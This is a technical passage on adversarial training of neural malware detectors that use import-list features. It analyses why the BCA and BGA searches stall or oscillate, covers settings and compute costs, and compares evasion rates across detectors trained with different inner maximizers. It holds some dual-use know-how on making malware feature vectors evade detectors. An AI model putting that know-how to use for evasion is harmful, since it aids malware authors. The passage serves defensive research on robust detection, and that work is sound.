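BCA can stop completely because it ranks the original imports. In the four-feature detector, replacing $-0.2 + 1.2x_1$ with $-0.6 + 1.6x_1$ leaves the scores of all eight corners unchanged, because both expressions equal 1.0 when $x_1 = 1$ and every version in $S(x)$ contains $x_1$. So (1,1,0,0) still evades detection.

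The entries at the starting corner are now 1.6, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. BCA selects $x_1$ and removes it, and the OR puts it back. The search is then at the starting corner with the same gradient, so it makes the same choice at all 50 steps. It returns the original malware, with a loss of 0.313, although adding a single feature would have given 0.974. Only the detector's scores for programs without $x_1$ have changed, and the attacker is not allowed to produce those programs.

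The released code has the same fault as the published formula. Its BCA function selects the largest entry over all features and applies the OR only after the flip. Its version of the greedy method, in the same file, first multiplies the gradient by $1 - x_j$, which sets the entry of every feature already present to zero. BCA needs a similar correction that excludes the original imports before finding the largest entry but keeps the added features in the ranking, so that BCA can still remove them.

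If the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features, BCA adds benign-looking features in order of weight, largest first. It stalls when the next one has a smaller weight than the most suspicious import already in the malware, because from then on it selects that import at every step. A program with one very suspicious import may therefore get no additions.

Training can itself bring on the stall. Suppose that the original four-feature detector trains repeatedly on this one malware sample with a learning rate of 0.1. BCA finds (1,1,0,0), and each training step raises the constant and the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount:

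| Training steps | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Score of (1,1,0,0) | BCA selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | −1.500 | −0.50 | $x_2$ |
| 1 | 1.262 | −1.438 | −0.31 | $x_2$ |
| 2 | 1.320 | −1.380 | −0.14 | $x_2$ |
| 3 | 1.374 | −1.326 | 0.02 | $x_1$ |

After three steps, the detector only barely labels (1,1,0,0) malicious. This corner still has by far the highest loss in $S(x)$, but BCA no longer reaches it and returns $x$. Further training on $x$ makes the stall worse because it raises the weight of $x_1$ but not that of $x_2$. In a full training run, benign programs that import $x_1$ would push its weight back down, so the stall may not be permanent.

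Published results suggest that the problem is real. On the naturally trained detector of 2018, BCA reached an evasion rate of 41.7% and the greedy method 99.7%, with the same number of steps. Both flip one bit at a time, so a limit on additions cannot explain the gap. In the released code, the main difference is that the greedy method ignores the imports already present. Rounding error may also contribute. When the detector is almost certain that a program is malware, the loss is so close to zero that single-precision arithmetic gives an inaccurate gradient. The code for the greedy method avoids this error by differentiating the logarithm of the benign output.

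Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, tested the same attacks on Android detectors. On a detector with 500 features, BCA changed an average of only 1.26 features per sample. A search that stalls almost immediately would produce this result, but they did not investigate the cause.

BGA is less exposed, because a large entry for an original import does not stop other bits from flipping at the same step. On the detector with $-0.6 + 1.6x_1$, its threshold is 1.23, so it flips both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and finds the worst corner as before. But the original imports do count towards the threshold. With $-1.4 + 2.4x_1$ the threshold rises to 1.52, just above the entry of 1.5 for $x_2$, and BGA stalls too. Such a stall is much less likely on a real import list. With 22,761 features, a single import can raise the threshold by at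 most 1/151 of its own entry, so it would take many suspicious imports to make BGA miss a damaging addition. Computing the threshold's root mean square over only the absent and added features would remove the effect.

### How BGA goes back and forth

BGA has trouble when several additions each raise the loss alone but lower it together. A detector with equal weights on the three benign-looking features shows this:

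$$s = x_1 - 1.2(x_2 + x_3 + x_4) + 4\max(0,\ x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1.5).$$

The malware sample is again (1,0,0,0), with a score of 1.0. Adding any one of the other three features lowers the score to −0.2, so the sample evades detection. The score rises again to 0.6 with two added features and 3.4 with all three, because the last term increases with padding.

At the start, the entries are 1.0 for $x_1$ and 1.2 for each of the other three features, and the threshold is 1.15. BGA adds those three features, which produces the version that is easiest to detect. The padding term is now active, so each of the three features raises the score by 2.8 per unit. Because their bits are now 1, their entries are 2.8, above the new threshold of 2.48. BGA therefore removes all three and returns to the starting version.

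BCA chooses one feature at a time. If it settles ties in favour of the lowest-numbered feature, the two searches proceed as follows:

| Step | BGA's corner | Score | BCA's corner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (1,1,1,1) | 3.4 | (1,1,0,0) | −0.2 |
| 2 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | (1,1,1,0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (1,1,1,1) | 3.4 | (1,0,1,0) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | (1,1,1,0) | 0.6 |

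BCA also goes back and forth, but it reaches an evading version at its first step and keeps it, with a loss of 0.798. BGA alternates between two corners for all 50 steps, never tests the six corners in between, and returns the original malware, with a loss of 0.313.

The released BCA code would fail on this example because it flips every bit that ties for the largest entry. Changing the three equal weights to 1.21, 1.20 and 1.19 breaks the tie. The code then adds only $x_2$ at the first step and evades detection, while BGA still flips all three features together.

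The padding term is inactive at the starting corner, so BGA cannot detect it from the gradient there. Each $a_j$ correctly predicts the effect of its own flip, but the error comes from adding three predictions as if they were independent. dFGSM failed on the earlier detector in much the same way, by rounding three features up together.

Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020), in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, note that using the gradient to flip several bits at once can "run in circles". Their search, GRAMS, halves the number of flips whenever the loss fails to rise. It is not known how often BGA oscillates on real detectors. In Podschwadt and Takabi's tests, malware altered by BGA evaded detection no more often than unaltered malware, which could mean that BGA oscillated, stalled or found nothing to flip.

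### How far each search can reach

BCA changes one bit per step, so it can add at most $k$ features. With $k = 50$, a program with 100 imports can end up with at most 150, or 149 in the released code. The greedy method has the same limit. Verwer and colleagues report that a search over import lists sometimes needs hundreds of flips to reach a local optimum, and that flipping one bit at a time improves the loss slowly when there are so many features. Raising $k$ lets BCA add more features, but each extra step requires another gradient computation.

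BGA has no such limit. If the bell-curve estimate holds, its first step takes the same program from 100 imports to about 3,700. Some of the most damaging versions may have that many imports, but BGA tests nothing between 100 and 3,700. If the damaging versions are those with 5 or 50 additions, BGA can skip them, as it skipped the version with one addition in the small example. BCA does test versions with 5 to 50 additions, provided it does not stall.

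## Settings, running cost and signs of a failing run

Every inner maximizer requires developers to set several values, most of which trade search quality against computation. Al-Dujaili and colleagues report results for only one set of values, so arguments for other values rely on the formulas and on later experiments, most of them with Android detectors.

### Steps, step size and rounding

The number of steps $k$ largely determines the compute required, because each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. More steps let BCA add more features and let dFGSM and rFGSM follow the gradient more closely. BGA benefits from more steps only as long as it keeps reaching binary feature vectors it hasn't visited.

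Training with a stronger search does not always produce a better detector. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained Android detectors with PGD, the multi-step gradient attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images, and with JSMA, the attack from which Grosse and colleagues derived their greedy method. PGD generally produced malware versions that fooled the detector with higher confidence, yet in 120 of 240 comparisons, JSMA training gave more robustness against attacks that produce working apps. A moderate $k$ is therefore worth testing before spending compute on a large one.

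Fixing $k$ leaves little choice of step size $\varepsilon$, because $k\varepsilon$ must exceed dFGSM's rounding threshold $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an entry needs 26 upward steps to exceed the threshold. Ten steps of 0.1 reach as far as 50 steps of 0.02 with a fifth of the computation, but they follow a curved loss less accurately.

When the number of steps times the step size is above 1, the search gives more weight to later gradients, which reflect the other features it has raised. For example, if an absent feature has a negative derivative for the first half of the search and a positive one for the second half, its entry ends at 0.5 after 50 steps of 0.02, but at 1 after 100 such steps.

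In attacks that use the raw gradient, the derivatives can be too small to move the search, as *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes. Using only the gradient's sign avoids this problem.

For dFGSM, a threshold below 0.5 adds features that rose during only part of the search, while a threshold near 1 adds only those that rose during almost all of it. rFGSM's random thresholds give training more variety but make a single attack weaker. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured this loss of strength by rounding the results of two attacks in three ways. Their own method, prioritized rounding, sorts the features by how far the attack moved them, then changes them one at a time until the detector labels the program benign.

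On a detector trained with rFGSM, an attack designed to change few features succeeded on 86.0% of malware with prioritized rounding, compared with 78.6% for the better of the other two rounding methods. Random rounding was the weakest overall for this attack. Crude rounding did much more harm to an attack that spreads many small changes over the features, cutting its success rate from 68.4% to 26.1%. Random rounding is therefore a poor choice for testing a detector, even if it helps to train one. Prioritized rounding would need a change before it could serve as an inner maximizer, because it stops at the first version that evades the detector, while training needs the version with the highest loss.

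### Where the search starts

Starting the search at the malware sample $x$ keeps it close to a real program. This also suits BCA, because its 50 steps then test versions of $x$ with few added features. However, a deterministic search from $x$ repeats the same path, and any failure, until the detector changes.

Starting the search with randomly added features varies its path. However, the released code's random start adds each absent feature with probability one half, so a program with 100 imports begins with about 11,300 extra imports. BCA can change only 50 bits from there, so it never tests a lightly modified program. Adding only a few random features to $x$ is a milder option.

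The search can also start from an earlier result. Li and colleagues describe an attack that runs several methods, keeps the version with the highest loss and starts the next round from it. In training, the search could similarly start from the version it found for the same sample in the previous epoch. Al-Dujaili and colleagues left the effect of the starting point to future work. Wherever the search starts, $x$ should remain among the candidates in the final comparison.

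### How much malware to include and alter

The share of malware in each batch is a separate setting from the share of that malware that the search alters, which is all of it in SLEIPNIR. More malware per batch makes the search take more compute and gives the malware loss more weight relative to false alarms. If malware is rare in the training data, weighting its loss more heavily can compensate without additional searches.

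Evidence is mixed on what share of the training programs to alter. Podschwadt and Takabi cite earlier experiments in which adding more than 100 adversarial examples left a network more vulnerable. Bostani and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 100% and found that deep networks often became more robust as it rose, with little loss of performance on unaltered programs. Linear detectors also became more robust, but they performed markedly worse on unaltered programs. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and performance on unaltered programs.

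### Choosing the final model

Al-Dujaili and colleagues kept the parameters with the lowest validation loss, but they do not say whether they altered the validation malware. Validating on unaltered malware takes little compute, but it can favour an early model that is not yet robust, because the loss then does not measure robustness.

Attacking the validation malware addresses this with a moderate amount of extra compute. The 2018 split implies about 3,800 malware samples for validation and 11,400 for training, so running the same search on both sets after every epoch would add about a third to the inner search's compute. Attacking a random subset or checking only every few epochs would add less.

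Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, used attacked validation data to choose their adversarial training settings. They maximized the score

$$J = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{TNR} - 0.95}{0.05}\right)\left(\text{TPR}_0\,\text{TPR}_{25}\,\text{TPR}_{50}\,\text{TPR}_{100}\right)^{1/4}.$$

TNR is the share of benign apps that the detector labels correctly, and $\text{TPR}_b$ is the share of malware that it detects when an attacker may change $b$ features. The first factor is zero if the detector flags 5% or more of benign apps. The second is a geometric mean, so a detector that fails completely at any one budget also scores zero, however well it detects unaltered malware.

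The validation attack should differ from the inner maximizer. If both use BCA, for example, a detector on which BCA stalls will look robust in both training and validation.

### Counting the cost

The 2018 paper does not give the total amount of computation, but its settings allow a simple estimate. Sixty percent of 38,000 files makes a training set of 22,800, or 1,425 batches of 16. Over 150 epochs, this gives 213,750 weight updates. With 50 search steps before each update, training needs about 10.7 million inner gradient passes, each over roughly eight malware samples.

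Fifty passes over half a batch cover as many samples as 25 passes over a full batch, so min-max training, including the weight update, processes about 26 times as many samples as natural training. On a graphics processor, eight samples may take almost as long as 16, so the ratio of running times could be closer to 51. If each inner pass took one millisecond, the search would take about three hours in total. The four methods need similar amounts of computation, because choosing which entries to move or flip takes little computation compared with calculating the gradient.

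Al-Dujaili and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card but report no training times. For Android detectors, Bostani and colleagues report that PGD and JSMA took 0.002 to 0.09 seconds per adversarial example, and that training took 4 to 140 hours per model. At those speeds, generating the roughly 1.7 million adversarial examples needed for Al-Dujaili and colleagues' 2018 run would take between 1 and 43 hours. This estimate is rough because the hardware and features differ.

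Attacks that modify real apps are far slower, at more than 200 seconds per example. Bostani and colleagues cut this to about one second by working out in advance which features each modification would change, then applying those changes directly to the vector. Even so, training a deep network this way could take around 15 hours per epoch. The four 2018 methods already work on vectors, so this shortcut would not speed them up.

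BGA and BCA loop once they return to an earlier corner, so stopping there gives the same result with less computation. GRAMS uses a different stopping rule, based on whether the loss rises.

### Free adversarial training

When standard adversarial training searches for an altered program, it uses the gradient with respect to the input and ignores the gradient with respect to the weights, which the same backward pass could provide with little extra computation. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, and each repetition, or replay, updates the weights and the perturbation together. Dividing the number of epochs by the number of replays keeps the total number of passes about the same as in ordinary training.

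Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues adapted the method to Android apps represented by 1,461,078 binary features. Their algorithm stores the changes in a vector $\delta$, whose entries are −1 for removing a feature, 0 for leaving it unchanged and 1 for adding it. The developers choose the number of replays and the maximum number of changed features.

1. Set $\delta$ to zero at the start of training.
2. Take a batch and apply $\delta$ to its programs, clipping every feature to between 0 and 1.
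3. Compute the loss and update the weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Select as many features as the cap allows, either at random or by taking the largest absolute gradient entries.
5. Add the sign of each selected gradient entry to $\delta$.
6. If $\delta$ now changes more features than the cap allows, reset randomly chosen entries to zero until it does not. Clip every entry to between −1 and 1.
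7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the chosen number of replays, then go on to the next batch without resetting $\delta$.

The method changes features only by whole units, so it never produces fractional values and needs no rounding. For import lists, restricting $\delta$ to 0 and 1 would enforce the addition-only rule. The selection should then skip imports the program already has, since adding them again has no effect.

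The published pseudocode updates the weights before it computes the feature gradient. Following that order literally requires a second backward pass and loses the saving in computation, so an implementation has to take both gradients from one pass. The pseudocode also perturbs benign programs, which SLEIPNIR does not perturb.

With the 2018 data and 150 nominal epochs, free training would need about 214,000 passes over full batches, the same number as natural training. This estimate is based on the algorithm because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report no running times. Free training saves computation but weakens the search for perturbations. Each replay trains on the current perturbation, even if an earlier one had a higher loss, and the first replay of a new batch uses changes left over from the previous batch.

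Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested the detectors with a genetic algorithm that uses only their output scores. The first three rows below use the same small network. Both free-trained versions used two replays and selected the largest gradient entries.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware detected, unaltered | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
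| Free training, cap 75 | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Free training, cap 100 | 1.6% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| Full DeepTrust system | 1.0% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

Free training roughly doubled detection at 25 changes. False alarms also rose, and the comparison was not made at equal false-alarm rates, so part of the gain may come from flagging more apps overall. The full system won the feature-space track of a 2025 competition on robust Android malware detection. It combines two free-trained networks in sequence and trains one of them on softened labels, so its results can't be attributed to free training alone. It still missed four fifths of the malware after 100 changes.

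The settings also transfer poorly between networks. In the small network, ten replays with a cap of 75 or 100 reduced detection of unaltered malware to below 50%, but the stronger network in the winning system detected 80.2% with ten replays and a cap of 100. The system's weaker network used two replays and a cap of 75, as in the second row of the table, but detected only 17.0% after 25 changes. These networks had different layers and regularization, so developers need to retune the replays and the cap for each architecture.

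*RoMA* (2025) also presents a fast form of adversarial training for malware, but it perturbs raw bytes, so it cannot directly replace a search over binary features.

### Warning signs and how to check them

**The search keeps returning $x$.** This can mean that the detector is robust or that the search is broken. Running the same search on a naturally trained detector helps to tell which, because a working search should fool that detector on most malware. A more direct check is to compute the loss after each possible single addition, for a few samples where the search returned $x$. For a program with 100 imports, this requires 22,661 forward passes, which can run in large batches. If any addition raises the loss, the search has missed a worse version. With BCA, the first thing to check is whether it repeatedly selects an original import for removal.

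**The loss does not rise over the steps.** For dFGSM and rFGSM, it helps to plot the loss before and after rounding the fractional point. If only the loss before rounding rises, rounding is cancelling the progress. If neither rises, the next check is the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. For BGA, a loss that alternates between two values suggests that the search is adding and removing the same features.

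**Few distinct versions appear.** The coverage ratio can show this during training if the count compares complete vectors. A search could produce up to 150 different versions of each sample over 150 epochs, so a ratio of 4 is still low. A high ratio can overstate variety, because versions that differ in one unimportant bit count as distinct. Recording how many features each version adds, and how often the search adds each feature, gives a better measure of variety.

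**Robustness holds only against the training attack.** Bostani and colleagues trained a deep network with PK-Greedy, an attack that knows the detector's parameters. The network gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid, which works without knowledge of the detector's internals. The same type of network trained with JSMA gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. A run can be checked for this problem by attacking the validation malware with at least two searches not used in training, one that uses gradients and one that uses only the detector's outputs.

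## How the four trained detectors compared

In the 2018 experiment, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six detectors on the same Windows files and attacked each one with every search. The detectors differ only in how training altered the malware, so we can compare the inner maximizers directly from the results.

### Six detectors and five attacks

The malware came from the VirusShare repository, and the benign programs came from internet download sites. Al-Dujaili and colleagues checked both with VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with many antivirus engines. They kept a file as benign only if no engine flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did. This excluded files flagged by at least one engine but no more than half, which probably made the test easier than everyday detection. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign files and put 3,800 of each in the test set.

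Each detector takes the 22,761 import bits as input and has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, which gives it about seven million parameters. One detector was trained with natural training, four were trained with SLEIPNIR, each using a different inner maximizer, and the sixth was trained on adversarial examples generated by the greedy method of Grosse and colleagues.

Each search then ran for 50 steps against every detector, using that detector's gradients, so the test assumes an attacker with a full copy of the detector. The table gives the evasion rates in percent, with one row per detector and one column per attack.

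| Detector | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Greedy | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Greedy | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 69.3 |

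No search returns a version with a lower loss than the original, so malware that evades a detector unaltered also evades it under every attack. The "Unaltered" column therefore holds the lowest value in each row, and an attack's own contribution is its value minus the unaltered one.

### Reading the table by row

The naturally trained detector catches 91.9% of unaltered malware. Under four of the five attacks, it catches 0.3%, or about 11 of the 3,800 test samples. Under BCA, it catches 41.7%, probably because the attack stalls.

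Training with rFGSM produced the most robust of the six detectors. None of the four new searches evades it more than 7.0% of the time. The greedy attack evades it 35.0% of the time by adding at most 50 imports, so about 1,330 test samples get through, compared with 217 when the samples are unaltered. In tests by Verwer and colleagues, later attacks that flip many bits at once evaded an rFGSM-trained detector up to 63.6% of the time.

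The BGA-trained detector has a worst-case evasion rate of 68.4%. The other two are barely better than natural training, at 99.2% for dFGSM and 99.5% for BCA. The dFGSM-trained detector keeps evasion below 30% under all four new searches and fails only under the greedy attack, while the BCA-trained detector fails under every attack except BCA.

These worst cases assume that the attacker uses one search on all the malware. An attacker could instead run all five on each sample and keep any version that evades. The published rates only bound how often this would succeed. For the rFGSM-trained detector, the combined rate is at least 35.0% and, adding up every attack's contribution, at most 37.8%. For the BGA-trained detector, it is between 68.4% and 100%, because dFGSM and the greedy method may succeed on different samples.

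### Reading the table by column

The strongest attack varies by detector. The greedy method does best against the detectors trained with dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA. But it evades the detector trained with the greedy method only 15.6% of the time, while both rounding methods evade that detector 69.3% of the time.

A likely reason is the number of imports each search adds. BCA and the greedy method add at most 50, while the formulas of dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA allow thousands. Each detector would then be weakest against malware padded much more or much less than the malware it trained on. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report how many imports each search added, so the published results can't confirm this.

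Which rounding method evades more often also depends on the detector. rFGSM evades the dFGSM-trained detector more often than dFGSM does (21.1% against 6.4%), but dFGSM evades the BGA-trained detector more often (39.6% against 17.8%). The two attacks differ only in their rounding, so it must account for these gaps. A test that uses only one kind of rounding can therefore miss many of the evasions that the gradient steps make possible.

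### Why a low rate against the training attack proves little

On the diagonal of the table, each detector faces the search it trained with, and the results look excellent. The attack adds nothing to the evasion rate of unaltered malware for dFGSM and BGA, 0.2 percentage points for rFGSM, 0.3 for BCA and 1.6 for the greedy method. Al-Dujaili and colleagues expected this resistance and took it as a sign that min-max training works as intended.

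However, a detector can get the same low evasion rate by changing so that the search no longer finds the damaging versions, as the four-feature detector did with BCA. The diagonal is misleading for the full-sized BCA-trained detector, which has an evasion rate of 7.9% under BCA but 99.5% under dFGSM and rFGSM. For the dFGSM-trained detector, dFGSM doesn't raise the evasion rate, but random rounding from the same fractional points raises it by 14.7 percentage points. So for at least 560 of the 3,800 test samples, an evading version existed that the fixed threshold missed.

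ALFA-group's released code chooses the final model in a way that gives each detector a further advantage against the attack it was trained on. After each epoch, the code attacks the validation malware with the same search it uses for training, then keeps the model with the lowest validation loss. For malware, that loss is the larger of the losses with and without the attack. Resistance to other attacks plays no part in the choice.

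### The cost on unaltered programs

All six detectors have similar accuracy on unaltered test files, but their errors split differently between false positives (benign programs flagged as malware) and false negatives (malware missed).

| Detector | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
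| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Greedy | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

Training with rFGSM lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points because fewer misses partly offset a large rise in false alarms. The test set is also half malware, which is far from typical. If 100 of 10,000 programs were malicious, the rFGSM-trained detector would raise about 1,170 false alarms, compared with 810 for natural training, and would catch two or three more malicious programs. Either number of false alarms would be hard to manage in practice.

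Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that false alarms rose because altered malware resembles benign programs, so a detector that learns to flag altered malware also flags some benign programs. They attribute the fall in false negatives to greater confidence in regions that contained few original malware samples.

The detector trained with the greedy method moved in the opposite direction, with half the false positives of the naturally trained detector and many more false negatives. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that this is because the greedy method raises the benign output and ignores the malicious one. That is doubtful, since raising one output always lowers the other. They did not test other explanations. The extra false negatives may arise because altered versions replace the originals during training. If the search nearly always finds a version that is harder to detect, the detector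 has almost no unaltered malware to learn from.

These differences also affect the robustness ranking, because a detector that flags more programs of every kind will usually flag more altered malware too. Part of rFGSM's advantage may therefore come from its higher false-positive rate. The BGA-trained and naturally trained detectors both flag 8.2% of benign programs, so the BGA-trained detector's better worst case, 68.4% against 99.7%, is a real gain on these attacks. The greedy-trained detector has almost the same worst case as the BGA-trained one, with half the false alarms. If its threshold were lowered until it also flagged 8.2% of benign programs, it would probably be the more robust of the two. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false-positive rate before attacking it.

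### One training run per detector

Neural networks that start from different random weights can end up with different weaknesses, so comparisons of training methods normally repeat each run several times. Al-Dujaili and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges. The script in ALFA-group's code trains each of the six detectors once, and its settings file, *parameters.ini*, fixes the random seed at 1. The file also sets 200 epochs where the paper gives 150, so the released code may differ from the version that produced the published results.

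With 3,800 test samples, a rate of 35.0% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of test malware alone. The rates for BGA (68.4%) and the greedy method (69.3%) are too close to rank the two. The gap between rFGSM and BGA is far too large for test sampling to explain, but each was run only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a new seed.

Verwer and colleagues provide a partial check on the 2018 figures. They trained rFGSM and BGA detectors again on closely related data, for 50 epochs. Under the rFGSM attack, evasion was 8.0% for the rFGSM-trained detector and 19.9% for the BGA-trained one, both about two points above the 2018 figures of 5.9% and 17.8%.

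The greedy attack matters more because it is the worst case for both detectors, but the evidence from Verwer and colleagues is unclear. Their evasion table gives a rate of 6.3% for the greedy attack on an rFGSM-trained detector, far below the 35.0% reported in 2018. That row is almost identical to the row for another detector, which suggests a copying error. A second table gives an F1 score of 0.604 for the same test, compared with 0.921 on unaltered malware. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If both tests produced the same number of false alarms and used as many benign as malicious files, a score of 0.604 means that about half of the altered malware evaded detection. The 2018 rate for rFGSM may therefore have been unusually low.

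### The coverage ratio

Attacking every detector with every search takes time and requires knowing which attacks to try. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted a number that developers could compute during training to predict robustness in general. They reasoned that a detector whose training covered more of the allowed set $S(x)$ should have fewer blind spots, meaning regions where it makes mistakes because it had no training examples.

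Their formal measure is the share of $S(x)$ that the inner maximizer $A$ produces during training, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{N}_{BS}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{y\,|S_A^*(x)|}{2^{z}}\right].$$

Here $S_A^*(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that $A$ produced, and $2^z$ is the size of $S(x)$, as before. The label $y$ is 0 for benign programs, so they contribute nothing. For any real import list, the value is practically zero, because training produces at most one new version of each sample per epoch.

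The published figures therefore use a simpler quantity, the coverage ratio, which is the number of distinct malware vectors used to train the detector divided by the number used in natural training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues counted these vectors with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items have already appeared. The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. Several hash functions map each vector to a few positions in the row. If any of the bits there is still 0, the vector must be new, so the count goes up by one and the filter sets those bits to 1. If all of them are already 1, the filter treats the vector as a repeat. Other vectors may have set those bits, so the filter can miss a new vector, but it never counts the same one twice. The default error rate in ALFA-group's code is one in a million, so this adds almost no error to the count.

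The next table sets the ratios beside the evasion rates. The average covers all five attacks.

| Detector | Coverage ratio | Average evasion | Worst-case evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| Greedy | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Natural | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |

BCA's ratio of 1.0 means its training produced hardly any new vectors, possibly because the search stalled on imports it could not remove.

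Al-Dujaili and colleagues point to a correlation between coverage and evasion, and ranking the detectors by coverage exactly matches ranking them by average evasion, with higher coverage going with lower evasion. The pattern fails for worst-case evasion, which matters more when the attacker can choose the attack. The greedy-trained detector has much lower coverage than the dFGSM-trained one, but its worst-case evasion rate is 30 points lower. Among the four new methods alone, the rankings by coverage and worst-case evasion do match, but two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24.

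The counting method raises further doubts because ALFA-group's code saves the count at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, and this epoch can differ between detectors. The ratio therefore partly measures how long each detector kept improving on the validation set. A ratio of 4.0 could come from a search that found something new in each of the first four epochs, or from one that found something new only a few times in 150 epochs.

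The shortened printout may have limited the count to six of the 22,761 features, which would also distort the comparison. A search that adds half of all missing imports will almost always change at least one of those six, while a search that adds 49 imports regardless of their position in the list will do so about 1% of the time. The ratio would then mostly reflect how many imports a search adds, and the low figures for BCA and the greedy method would be little evidence of how varied their versions were.

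Even a correct count of the versions does not show where they lie relative to benign programs, a limitation that Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge in their measure. Training on a thousand versions that each have 11,000 extra imports may not help the detector recognize a version with ten. Similarly, *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) found good robustness on test images close to the training data, but easily found failures in regions that the training data covered poorly.

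More recent malware research also supports the idea that variety in training examples helps. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared two sources of altered malware for adversarial training: attack policies that learn by trial and error across many samples, and an attack that optimizes each sample separately. Training on malware from the learned policies made the detector more robust against an attacker it had not seen, which the paper attributes to more diverse examples. But the two sources also differ in other ways, so this comparison, like the 2018 one, can't isolate the effect of diversity.

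### What the visual analysis adds

In the 2018 test results, rFGSM ranked first for robustness, followed by BGA, dFGSM, BCA and natural training. Huang and colleagues asked whether the same order would be visible in plots of these detectors based mostly on training data. They did not include the greedy attack or the detector trained with the greedy method.

**Loss progression.** The step-by-step loss plots for rFGSM and the other three searches all show the same contrast between the naturally trained detector and the one trained with that search. The plots show each adversarially trained detector only against the search it trained with (the diagonal of the evasion table), so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

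Huang and colleagues ran each search from one malware sample and from 200 random points in its allowed set, then plotted histograms of the final losses. The detectors trained with dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA had losses close to 0 under all four searches, so the histograms do not distinguish them. The BCA-trained detector was the weakest, resisting only BCA.

They also make the dFGSM-trained detector, which the greedy attack evades 99.2% of the time, look much safer than it is. The random starting points may be part of the reason. If they are uniform over $S(x)$, almost all of them are heavily padded, like the versions that dFGSM training is likely to cover.

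**Loss landscapes.** The third method changes the detector and leaves the programs alone. It is based on a hypothesis about ordinary neural networks: if the loss stays low when the parameters change somewhat, the network tends to do better on new data. Huang and colleagues drew two random directions, $\delta$ and $\eta$, in the space of parameters and scaled them layer by layer to the size of the trained weights. They then computed the average loss at

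$$\theta + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta$$

for values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −2 and 2 in steps of 0.25, which gives a grid of 289 points. They plotted each landscape twice, once with altered malware from the detector's own search and once with altered malware from all four.

With malware from all four searches, the landscapes for rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM stayed flat and smooth, while those for BCA and natural training became chaotic. This comparison again separates BCA from the other three but does not rank those three. It also requires running the other searches, and anyone who has run them can measure the evasion rates directly.

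A landscape would be more useful if it could reveal a weak detector using only that detector's own search. Huang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the BCA landscape does this. In the text, they describe a small bump that could indicate poor training, but in the figure's caption they call the same landscape flat and use it as proof that flatness does not imply robustness. The plots show only two random directions among some seven million, so a small bump would be weak evidence in any case.

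**Decision maps.** The last method shows where the altered malware lies relative to the boundary between the benign and malicious labels. It uses a self-organizing map, a 50-by-50 grid of cells that each hold a vector of 22,761 numbers. Training adjusts these vectors so that similar programs land in the same cell or nearby ones. Huang and colleagues trained the maps on 1,000 examples of each type of program, coloured each cell by the detector's probability that the cell's vector is benign, and marked where the programs landed.

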